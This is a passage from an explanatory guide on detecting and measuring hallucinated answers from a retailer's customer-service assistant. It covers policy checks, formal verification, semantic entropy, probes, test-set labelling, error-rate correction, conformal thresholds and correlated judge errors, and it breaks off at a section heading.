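Suppose the assistant corrects itself and tells the customer, "You can return the headphones within 30 days of ordering, and you'll get the full price back." Both claims match the policy, but the reply doesn't mention that she has to pay the postage herself. She might have kept the headphones if she had known.

The supported-claim score is 100%, but it counts only the claims in the answer, so it doesn't reflect what is missing. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of a biography of Mary I of England whose facts are accurate. It explains that her father's annulment removed her from the line of succession, but not how she was restored to it and became queen. They recommend publishing the score with the average number of facts per answer and the share of questions that the model declined. Otherwise, a model could improve its score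 by writing less.

The SAFE paper also scores completeness, by comparing the number of supported facts with a target. *FactAlign* (2024) uses this measure with a target of 100 facts. That target is reasonable for an essay on a broad topic, but on a question about returns it would reward a long reply about headphones that still left out the cost of postage.

Besides checking whether the policy supports each claim in the answer, the retailer can have the checker check whether the answer mentions each policy condition that applies. The head of returns, who owns the entry, could list the conditions for a change-of-mind return as follows.

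| Condition | Applies to this customer? | In the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, counted from the order date | Yes | Yes |
| Customer pays the postage | Yes | No, so the reply fails |
| No returns of sale items | No, she paid full price | Not needed |

The order record keeps the list short by ruling out conditions that don't apply to her. If the program doesn't know whether she bought the headphones in a sale, the reply should mention the exclusion. Somebody still has to decide which conditions belong on the list, because customers will skim an answer that recites every exception. A good test is whether knowing about the condition might change what a customer does. The cost of postage passes, and the name of the delivery company usually doesn't.

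## Checking rules, figures and statements that no document covers

When an answer contains a price, a date or an order status, a program can compare it with the value in a database, so no model has to judge whether a passage supports it. Checking an answer against a policy with several conditions takes more preparation, because somebody has to rewrite the policy as rules that a program can apply. If there is neither a record nor a rule, the operator can only look for signs that the model is guessing, which are much weaker evidence.

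### Comparing an answer with a database field

Suppose the retailer's assistant tells a customer, "We refunded €89.95 on Monday." The program picks out the event, the amount and the day, and works out which date "Monday" was. It then compares each value with the matching field in the order record. If the record shows €84.95, the answer is wrong.

The comparison is simple, so mistakes come from the steps around it. If the customer has two open orders, the program may look up the wrong one, so it should take the order number from her login rather than guess it from the conversation. A status can also change between the answer and the check, so the log should include the time of the lookup.

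The wording of a field can also mislead. "Refunded" in the order system may mean only that the retailer has told its bank to pay. In that case, the field supports "we have sent your refund" but not "the money is in your account". Someone who knows the system should write down once which statements each field supports.

The retailer can avoid some of these checks by having the program insert the values. The model writes a sentence with gaps for the amount and the date, and the program fills them from the record. The model then can't get a digit wrong, but it can still select the wrong field, such as the order total instead of the refund.

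### Turning a policy into logical rules

The answer to "Can I send these boots back?" depends on the order date, the reason for the return and whether the boots were in a sale, so no single field contains it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks for such questions. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

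First, a language model reads the policy and writes a list of variables, each with a plain description, and a set of rules that connect them. For the retailer, one rule might be that a customer who ordered on or after 1 October 2026 and has changed her mind cannot return the goods once more than 30 days have passed. Staff can inspect and correct the rules before anyone uses them.

When the assistant answers a question, language models translate the conversation into the same variables, as premises (what is known about the customer) and a conclusion (what the assistant told her). A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, then looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If there is no such case, the answer is valid. If the conclusion is false in every case where the rules and premises hold, the answer is invalid. If it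 is true in some of those cases and false in others, the answer probably leaves out a condition.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 fee for using a discount. Visitors can cover up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. Tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. She would pay $35.75 without credits, but if she buys $15 of credits for $9, the total is $35.34, which she can afford. The solver found this case, while two older Claude models judged the chatbot's answer correct.

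### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. The figure is AWS's own, and a buyer could easily misread it.

The result above 99% in An and colleagues' tests is for soundness, which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. The system made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives 99.4%. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and they acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining. Their system approved only 169 of 1,131 sound answers and was right in 42.4% of all decisions.

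The table converts their counts into detection and false alarm rates, treating every answer that a checker did not approve as flagged.

| Checker | Unsound answers flagged | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 98% | 85% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 95% | 72% |
| Model judge, three votes must agree | 95% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 91% | 45% |
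| MiniCheck | 65% | 16% |

The logical check is the strictest of these, but not necessarily the best choice for every operator. At these rates, it would flag about 21,000 of the invented retailer's 25,000 weekly answers on prices and terms, and nearly all of the flagged answers would be correct. The test used rules that nobody had corrected. The researchers made its faulty answers by altering the conditions in correct ones, so real mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

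Correcting the rules helped in a small test on Ryanair's refund policy. With the uncorrected rules, the system approved 2 of 18 unsound answers and 11 of 44 sound ones. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved none of the unsound answers and 20 of the sound ones, although those people had seen some of the test questions.

Much of this work was about the policy itself. It first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then later makes exceptions, for example for passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation had treated both the rule and the exceptions as absolute, so they contradicted each other. The policy also offers a refund after a five-hour delay but does not make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway qualify, which only the airline can decide.

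Feedback from the solver can also help a model revise its answer. On corrected policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is a long wait for a customer in a chat.

A verdict of "valid" covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The check may return "valid" if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

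### Proofs that start from the data

A logical check can be perfect and still start from an invented figure. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, a paper from July 2026, tries to prevent this by requiring a proof that starts from values a program has read from the source. The system uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, whose core program accepts a proof only if every step follows. It works in four steps:

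1. A language model rewrites the question as a formal statement to prove.
2. The model calls tools that read cells from a table or calculate with them. Each result comes with a record of the query, the source and the value, which the model cannot produce itself.
3. Interpretation rules, audited in advance, connect what a cell stores with what a claim asserts. The retailer's note on what "refunded" means would be such a rule.
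4. The model proposes an answer with a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the system labels the answer "verified". Otherwise it abstains.

Ren tested the system on 120 unambiguous questions about tables, with formal statements prepared beforehand. It answered all 120 correctly. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 114 correctly when it had the same tools but no proofs, and 107 when it had only the table.

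Ren also altered tables so that they contradicted what the models had learned in training, for example by making Mont Blanc lower than Monte Rosa. With tools alone, Sonnet followed the table in 16 of 20 questions when the changes were extreme and in 18 of 20 when they were subtle. With proofs, it followed the table every time. But a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, followed the table every time with tools alone, so proofs are not always necessary. The retailer faces the same kind of conflict when its new 30-day limit contradicts the 60 days on old web pages.

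The perfect score depended on the prepared statements. When Sonnet had to write them itself, it answered 101 of the 120 questions correctly, fewer than with plain tools. In four cases it misformulated the question and so proved the wrong thing. The system withheld eight answers, and the other seven cases involved ambiguous questions or errors in the reference answers. The stronger Claude Opus misformulated two questions. Ren also lists as limits that all the tests used single tables and that a wrong interpretation rule can lead the system to certify a wrong claim.

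### Why translation is the weak step

Amazon's solver and Ren's proof checker both reason correctly from their input, so most of the risk lies in translating ordinary language into formal terms. Suppose a customer of the invented retailer writes, "I got the boots on 5 October. How long do I have?" The assistant answers, "Until 4 November", and the translator records 5 October as the order date. The solver approves the answer because it is correct for an order placed that day. But she ordered the boots on 29 September, so she has 60 days, until 28 November.

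Amazon's system reduces such errors by having three language models translate the same text and approving it only if the translations agree in meaning. In An and colleagues' test, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but approvals of sound answers also fell, from 317 to 169. Requiring agreement wouldn't help if all three models read "got" as "ordered". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced a tool that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguous translations.

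Good test material is hard to find because people also disagree about what sentences mean. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that translates requirements into formal logic, removed 48% of the examples in existing test collections after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. Its main obstacle in driving law was a lack of formal terms for what the law describes. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form.

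A mistranslated rule can also pass most tests. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks the actions of AI agents against a formal policy, describes work on detecting wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. For example, if the policy allows returns after "30 days or fewer" but the retailer's rule allows them after "fewer than 30 days", tests on day 10 and day 45 give the right result, and only a test on day 30 reveals the mistake. The retailer should test every limit at its edge, including with orders from 30 September and 1 October.

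It can also reduce how much needs translating. If the order date, the price paid and the sale status come straight from the order record, the model has to translate only what the assistant promised.

### Semantic entropy: measuring how much the answers vary

The retailer has no rule on whether a postal strike pauses the 30 days, so it has nothing to compare the model's answer with. It can still ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree.

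Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "You still have 30 days" and "the strike doesn't extend the 30 days" belong together despite their different wording. Finally, a formula measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

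semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*p* is the share of answers in a group, and Σ means adding the results for all groups. Suppose five of the ten answers keep the 30-day limit, three pause it during the strike and two add a week. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.49. The table compares this with other invented results.

| Ten answers to the same question | Semantic entropy |
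|---|---|
| All mean the same | 0 |
| Nine agree, one differs | 0.47 |
| Groups of five, three and two | 1.49 |
| All ten differ | 3.32 |

A common way to rate such a score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues measured 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. Those models are now old. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports values between 0.66 and 0.78 on three small open models, two of them newer.

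The grouping can cause false alarms. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The program put them in different groups, so the model appeared uncertain even though the answers were compatible.

### Probes: reading the model's internal activity

While a model writes an answer, it computes thousands of numbers for each word. A probe is a small formula that turns those numbers into an estimated probability that the word is part of an error. It adds almost no delay, because the model already computes the numbers to write the answer.

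Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. To get labelled examples, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark which details in about 25,000 answers had support. In a separate test with planted errors, the same labelling method found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct details.

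On long answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90. At a false alarm rate of 10%, this version detected 72% of the invented details, while semantic entropy detected 39%.

Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for production. When they used the probe to stop doubtful answers, reducing errors meaningfully also stopped about half of the correct answers. Their method also targets invented details, not false connections between real ones, so a probe of this kind may miss "60 days", an ordinary period that the assistant has attached to the wrong order.

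An operator usually can't read a commercial model's internal numbers, but it could pass the finished answer through an open model that has its own probe. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, AUROC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when a probe judged another model's text, but all the probes did worse on text from larger models. A retailer whose assistant runs on a leading commercial model can therefore expect worse results than these.

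### Combining several signals

No single score works best everywhere, so Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) combined four in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. All four, including semantic entropy, measured how much 20 answers to the same question differed.

Combining them needs some care. If each score wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, flagging an answer whenever any score is high would wrongly flag about 34% of them, assuming the scores err independently (1 − 0.9⁴). The method avoids this by first collecting questions that the model answers correctly, called a calibration set. For each new question and each score, it calculates how unusual the result would be among those questions:

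*p* = (1 + number of calibration questions that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + size of the calibration set)

With 999 calibration questions, of which 19 score at least as high, *p* is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. The method sorts the four values of *p* from lowest to highest, compares each with its own limit, and flags the question if any value is within its limit. For a target false alarm rate of 10%, and leaving out a small safety margin, the limits are 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Values of 2%, 2.2%, 5% and 20% would raise a flag because the second is below 2.4%. The 2% alone would not be enough, because the limit for the lowest value is 1.2%.

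At a 10% false alarm rate, the combination detected 57 to 71% of the problem questions in one collection and 82 to 91% in another, depending on which of four open models answered. Other methods sometimes did better, but the combination avoided the worst failures. For example, one of the four scores, which compares wording, detected only 30% of the problem questions for one model, while the combination detected 86%.

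These results need two qualifications. The theory guarantees the false alarm rate if the calibration set is large enough, but the researchers chose the overall strictness by trial and error to reach 10%. They also labelled each answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer, and counted a question as a problem if three of its 20 answers failed that test. This definition includes questions on which the model's answers are merely inconsistent, which are the easiest for such scores to detect.

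### Errors that the model repeats

All four scores depend on answers varying, so combining them doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the invented retailer's old 60-day limit appeared on many websites for years, a model without the returns page might answer "60 days" ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy of those answers would be zero, the same as if the model had answered "30 days" ten times.

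Farquhar and colleagues aimed their method at "confabulations", by which they meant wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They said it does not help with systematic errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for nearly the opposite, a wrong answer that persists however one rewords the question. An operator whose vendor promises to detect confabulations should ask which kind the vendor means.

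Li, Dai and Li found that when a Llama model hallucinated, its ten answers were identical about 12% of the time. At that rate, if an assistant gave 200 false answers without a source, 24 would get a perfect consistency score. The number could be higher, because answers can repeat the same error in different words. Training the models to vary their answers improved detection in most of the researchers' tests, but an operator that rents a finished model may be unable to retrain it.

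Rewording the question exposes some errors that the model repeats each time it answers. If a customer writes, "I know I have 60 days, but where do I send it?", the model may repeat "60 days" in every answer, yet answer "30 days" to the neutral question "How long do I have?" An error that the model learned in training can persist however the question is worded.

Probes don't depend on repeated answers, so they can catch some errors that sampling misses. But a low probe score means only that the model's internal activity doesn't resemble the activity that accompanied errors in the probe's training examples. None of these methods checks a statement against the facts or the retailer's policy, so a low score doesn't prove that the statement is true.

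### When the assistant should not answer without a source

The retailer should not let its assistant state prices, contract terms or account facts without a source. The retailer decides its own terms, so if it has no rule on postal strikes, there is no correct answer. If the model gave the same answer ten times, it would only be repeating a guess, and a customer could still rely on it. This restriction should also apply when a source exists but the program can't reach it, so the assistant shouldn't tell a customer that a refund has gone out while the order system is down.

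Health, safety and legal advice needs at least as strict a rule, as do damaging claims about named people or businesses. For example, the claim "These gloves contain no latex" needs to be checked against the manufacturer's specification, even if the model repeats it consistently.

For general questions, such as how to clean suede, banning answers without a source would do more harm than good. Models often answer such questions correctly, customers can easily check the answers elsewhere, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. The retailer could let the assistant answer these questions without a source and use semantic entropy to hold back answers that vary widely. It should still apply the stricter rule if the answer includes a promise, such as "and if it stains, we'll replace them".

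This policy will frustrate some customers, who will get a refusal or wait for a person when the model's guess would have been right. The retailer can make this happen less often by recording refused questions and having the owner of each subject add rules for the common ones.

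## Testing the checker and setting its threshold

Before the hypothetical retailer relies on a checker, it should measure the detection rate (the share of false answers the checker flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound answers it flags). Both require a test set of answers that people have marked as false or sound. These should be real answers from the retailer's own assistant, because results on other people's data are a poor guide to how the checker will perform on the retailer's.

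### Labelling a test set

The raters who label the answers first need a definition of "false". *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automatic labels on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. The human raters looked for contradictions and untrue details, while many automatic methods in effect penalised anything the reference answer didn't support, including true additions. The automatic labels agreed with the human ones much less than two humans agreed with each other. Rewriting the instructions to ask about factual correctness helped most of the model judges. The retailer's raters should therefore record whether the policy supports an answer and, separately, whether an answer that no policy covers is true.

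Two raters should label each answer without seeing the checker's verdict or each other's labels. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people do this for 80 simulated conversations with a coffee brand's ordering assistant. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but chance alone would have produced 74% agreement because most conversations had no defect. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. One rater found 15 defects and the other found 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one rater had missed a defect.

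A third person should decide whenever one or both raters mark an answer as false. Two people can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, splitting the difference would lose real errors, and both can be wrong when they agree. For returns, the third person could be the head of returns, with the policy and the order record at hand. Chen and colleagues, who had people label each sample up to six times, warn that even the most careful raters can miss subtle errors in long texts. Checking answers against a short returns policy should be easier.

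Some disagreements will remain because the policy is unclear. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) cites research showing that raters' disagreements are systematic and that relabelling can substantially change a benchmark's results. The retailer should set aside the answers affected by an unclear policy and ask the policy's owner to clarify the rule.

Finding enough false answers takes the most work. If 2% of answers are false, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20, too few to tell a detection rate of 80% from one of 65%. Staff can add false answers from complaints, but complaints include only the errors that customers noticed. If the only false answers in the test set were ones the checker had flagged, its measured detection rate would be 100%, so staff also need to read a random sample of the answers it passed.

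### What the checker's flags are worth

Suppose 2% of the invented retailer's 100,000 weekly answers are false, and the checker has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Sound answers | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flagged answers are false, so the checker's precision is about 25%. Precision is low even though the checker wrongly flags only one sound answer in twenty, because there are 49 sound answers for every false one.

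The checker is still useful. Among the answers it passes, 0.4% are false, down from 2% before checking. Reading all the flagged answers would take staff about 108 hours at a minute each, compared with nearly 1,670 hours for the whole week's answers. Finding the errors it missed is much slower because only one passed answer in 234 is false, so staff would have to read for almost four hours, on average, to find each one.

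Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The checker classifies 94.7% of the answers correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly. To improve precision, the retailer should first reduce false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise precision to 62%, while catching every false answer at the current false alarm rate would raise it only to 29%.

### Why benchmark results do not carry over

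Public benchmarks contain a far higher share of false answers than a working assistant should give. Chen and colleagues list the share for several benchmarks. They raised it in their own, TRIVIA+, by selecting questions on which one model's answers had little in common with the reference. The table shows the precision the retailer's checker would have on each benchmark if its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same.

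| Collection of answers | Share that is false | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 50% | 94% |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 90% |
| RAGTruth, questions and answers | 29% | 87% |
| The retailer's traffic | 2% | 25% |
| The same traffic with a much better assistant | 0.1% | 2% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% precision for a checker whose flags would be wrong three times out of four at the retailer. The last row also means that precision falls as the assistant improves, so lower precision isn't necessarily a sign that the checker has got worse.

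The detection and false alarm rates are unlikely to stay the same either. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity and found that none did better than chance on data unlike their training data. Results for other types of checker vary, and only a test on the retailer's own answers can show what the rates will be.

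### Recovering the true error rate

A manager who sees that the checker flagged 6.5% of answers might report an error rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true figure. The correction follows from how flags arise. If *r* is the true share of false answers, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

flagged rate = *d* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives:

*r* = (flagged rate − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

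For the retailer, this is (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.015 ÷ 0.75 = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for model judges and notes that it assumes the judge is better than random guessing, so *d* must be larger than *f*.

The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate were 4%, the same 6.5% flag rate would mean that 3.3% of answers were false, and if it were 6%, only 0.7% would be. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for social media posts, finding that false alarms account for most of the error when the thing counted is rare. The retailer therefore needs many labelled sound answers to measure the false alarm rate, as well as enough false ones to measure detection.

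The formula also becomes unstable when *d* and *f* are close, because it divides by their difference. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured a difference of 0.09 for one judge on one model's answers to biology questions. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator more than ten times larger. On another model's answers to the same questions, the difference was 0.38. Fiedler found that using one set of labels for both models can reverse their ranking. If the retailer changes its assistant's model, it should measure the checker's rates again before claiming that the error rate has fallen.

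No correction can recover the true defect rate from a checker that flags nothing. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic gate that Zhang and colleagues studied raised no flags, while people confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true defect rate is.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

The retailer could ignore the checker and estimate the error rate from a random sample that people label. Prediction-powered inference starts from such a sample and uses the checker's verdicts on all the other answers to make the estimate more precise:

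estimated rate = human rate in the sample + *w* × (flagged rate in all traffic − flagged rate in the sample)

The weight *w* determines how much the checker's results change the estimate. Suppose people find 22 false answers in a random sample of 1,000, a rate of 2.2%. The checker flags 7.0% of the same sample but 6.5% of all traffic, so the sample probably contains slightly more errors than usual. With a weight of 0.24, the estimate becomes 2.2% + 0.24 × (6.5% − 7.0%), or about 2.1%.

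A biased checker does not bias this estimate, because its errors affect both flagged rates equally and cancel out on average. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), this holds for any fixed weight, and a suitable weight makes the estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone. An unsuitable weight can make it less precise. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, calculated for the invented retailer's rates and 1,000 randomly chosen human labels.

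| Method | Margin around 2% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.9 percentage points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight, 0.24 | ±0.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 | ±1.4 |
| Correction from detection and false alarm rates | ±1.9 |

The checker adds little here because most of its flags are false alarms. If its false alarm rate were 1%, the best weight would make the 1,000 labels as useful as nearly 2,000. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and others that when a judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

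The correction formula comes last in the table, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that it remains unbiased when the share of false answers changes, provided that the checker still flags the same share of false answers and the same share of sound ones. Suppose the retailer's true rate of false answers doubles to 4% after its labels are complete. The checker then flags 8% of answers, and the formula gives 4%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels and a weight of 0.24 gives only about 2.4%, because it assumes the labels are a random sample of current traffic.

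The retailer can therefore use the correction for a quick weekly figure, and label a fresh random sample for a figure it plans to publish. Staff should choose what to label by a rule fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume that earlier results don't affect what gets labelled next, although newer versions allow them to.

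### Setting the threshold from costs

Many checkers give a probability that an answer is false, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging it. A common choice is 50%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is as bad as a missed error.

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is false. Passing it has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when:

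*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a false alarm costs a retailer $2 in delay and staff time, and a miss costs $50. The threshold for flagging an answer is then a 2 ÷ 52, or about 4%, chance that it is wrong, so the retailer should flag even an answer that is 95% likely to be sound.

At these costs, a precision of 25% can be acceptable. Without a checker, 2,000 false answers cost $100,000 a week. With the checker described above, 4,900 false alarms cost $9,800 and 400 misses cost $20,000, a total of $29,800. This assumes that flagging a false answer prevents the whole loss and costs nothing. If a person has to read every flagged answer for $2, the retailer also pays for the correct flags, but the threshold barely changes, to 2 ÷ 50, or exactly 4%.

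Different claims need different thresholds. By the retailer's earlier estimates, a false return period puts €24 at stake and a false opening time 80 cents. If a false alarm costs €2, the thresholds are about 8% for return periods and 71% for opening times. A person should check every claim about latex in gloves, so this calculation doesn't apply to those.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 4 in every 100 answers scored at 4% are false. Suppose the checker scores a group of answers at 1% when 6% of them are false. They all pass, at an expected cost of $3 each, although flagging them would have cost $1.88 each. The retailer can test calibration by sorting labelled answers into groups with similar scores and counting the false ones in each. The groups near the threshold must be large, because 100 answers at 4% contain only about four errors, too few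 to estimate the rate reliably.

A vendor's probabilities may be calibrated for a benchmark and still be wrong for the retailer. If 35% of the benchmark's answers were false and only 2% of the retailer's are, the odds that an answer is false shrink by a factor of about 26. A score of 50% then corresponds to a probability of about 3.7%, just below the threshold. This conversion assumes that false answers are similar in both places and that sound answers are too. The retailer should test that assumption on its own labels.

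### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods avoid the need for calibrated probabilities. The operator states what error rate it will accept, and the method finds a threshold from labelled examples. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a version called conformal risk control. To limit false alarms to 5%, it takes *n* labelled sound answers and picks the strictest threshold for which:

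(sound answers flagged + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.05

With 999 sound answers, the threshold must be set so that the checker flags at most 49 of them. This guarantees that the checker will flag no more than 5% of future sound answers, averaged over all the sets of 999 that the retailer might have drawn. An unlucky set could still lead to 6%. A stronger guarantee keeps the rate within the limit for, say, 95% of possible sets, but it usually needs more labels and a more cautious threshold, which catches fewer errors.

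The operator can instead use labelled false answers to limit misses. With 50 such answers and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss at most four of them. But the guarantee then doesn't cover false alarms. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a checker that compares the meanings of texts numerically and was set to catch 95% of hallucinations. On RAGTruth it caught 94.5% but wrongly flagged 87.7% of the sound answers. On HaluEval it wrongly flagged all the sound answers. A buyer who hears of a "95% guarantee" should ask which error it limits and how often the other occurs.

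All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which roughly means that new answers come from the same mix as the labelled ones. A new returns policy, a rush of Christmas orders or a change to the search program can break this assumption. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, warn that the guarantee doesn't hold in general for retrieval-augmented systems, because exchangeability depends on how retrieval works.

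A model's settings matter even when the model itself stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions. They aimed for sets of options that contained the right answer 90% of the time. When the settings were identical for labelling and use, the sets contained it 90.2% of the time. When only the randomness setting or the numerical precision differed, the average fell to 63.9%. A vendor might change either to save money without telling the retailer.

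The guarantee also depends on the quality of the labels and documents. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a language model to label its examples, and acknowledges that systematic errors in those labels weaken the guarantee. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) guarantees only that relevant evidence stays in the selection if the search found it, not that a claim is true. If the retailer's labels came from a page that still gave 60 days, a conformal threshold would limit errors measured against that outdated figure rather than the current policy.

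### Monitoring as answers arrive

Schirmer and colleagues apply their threshold while a model is still writing. After each step, a second model estimates whether the text so far is sound, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below the threshold. Their false alarm limit covers the whole answer, however many steps it has. On mathematics problems, this simple monitor stayed within its limits and detected wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than more elaborate methods.

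The monitor caught more errors when its estimates were better. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, it caught over 90% of the wrong solutions when the estimates came from a model trained to check mathematics, but only about half when they came from the word probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions. It stayed within the limit on false alarms in both cases, so meeting that limit doesn't show that a monitor is useful.

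Repeatedly testing whether the checker still works also makes false alarms more likely. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that an ordinary certificate covers a single test planned in advance, while operators test often and keep changing their systems.

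"Anytime-valid" methods limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Many work like a gambler who starts with €1 and repeatedly bets that something has changed. If nothing has, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm set to go off at €20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so while nothing has changed, however often staff look.

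These methods can be slow. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) shows that a monitor with a constant bet loses much of its stake during a long run without any change, and then needs correspondingly more evidence to detect one. Some methods can also raise an alarm when scores change, even if the checker misses no more errors than before. The false alarm guarantee can fail when the monitor has to estimate the odds from data. One anytime-valid method that Schirmer and colleagues tested exceeded its false alarm limit in two settings.

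### Errors that judges share

Having several model judges vote may not save a retailer much of this work. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

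A judge is lenient towards a model that makes the same mistakes, because it approves wrong answers that it would also have given. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it judges.

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to what a checker does with a policy. On the main set of 1,000 examples, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on that set and better on two others. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together. Most of the judges were models from 2025 or earlier, but Kim and colleagues'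 results give no reason to expect that greater accuracy alone will stop judges from making the same mistakes.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models made many of the same errors as general language models. For the retailer, shared errors matter most when the judge has to interpret a message, such as deciding whether "I got the boots on 5 October" gives an order date. Ordinary code that compares two dates doesn't misread messages in this way, but it still has to be given the right date.

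### Who verifies the verifier

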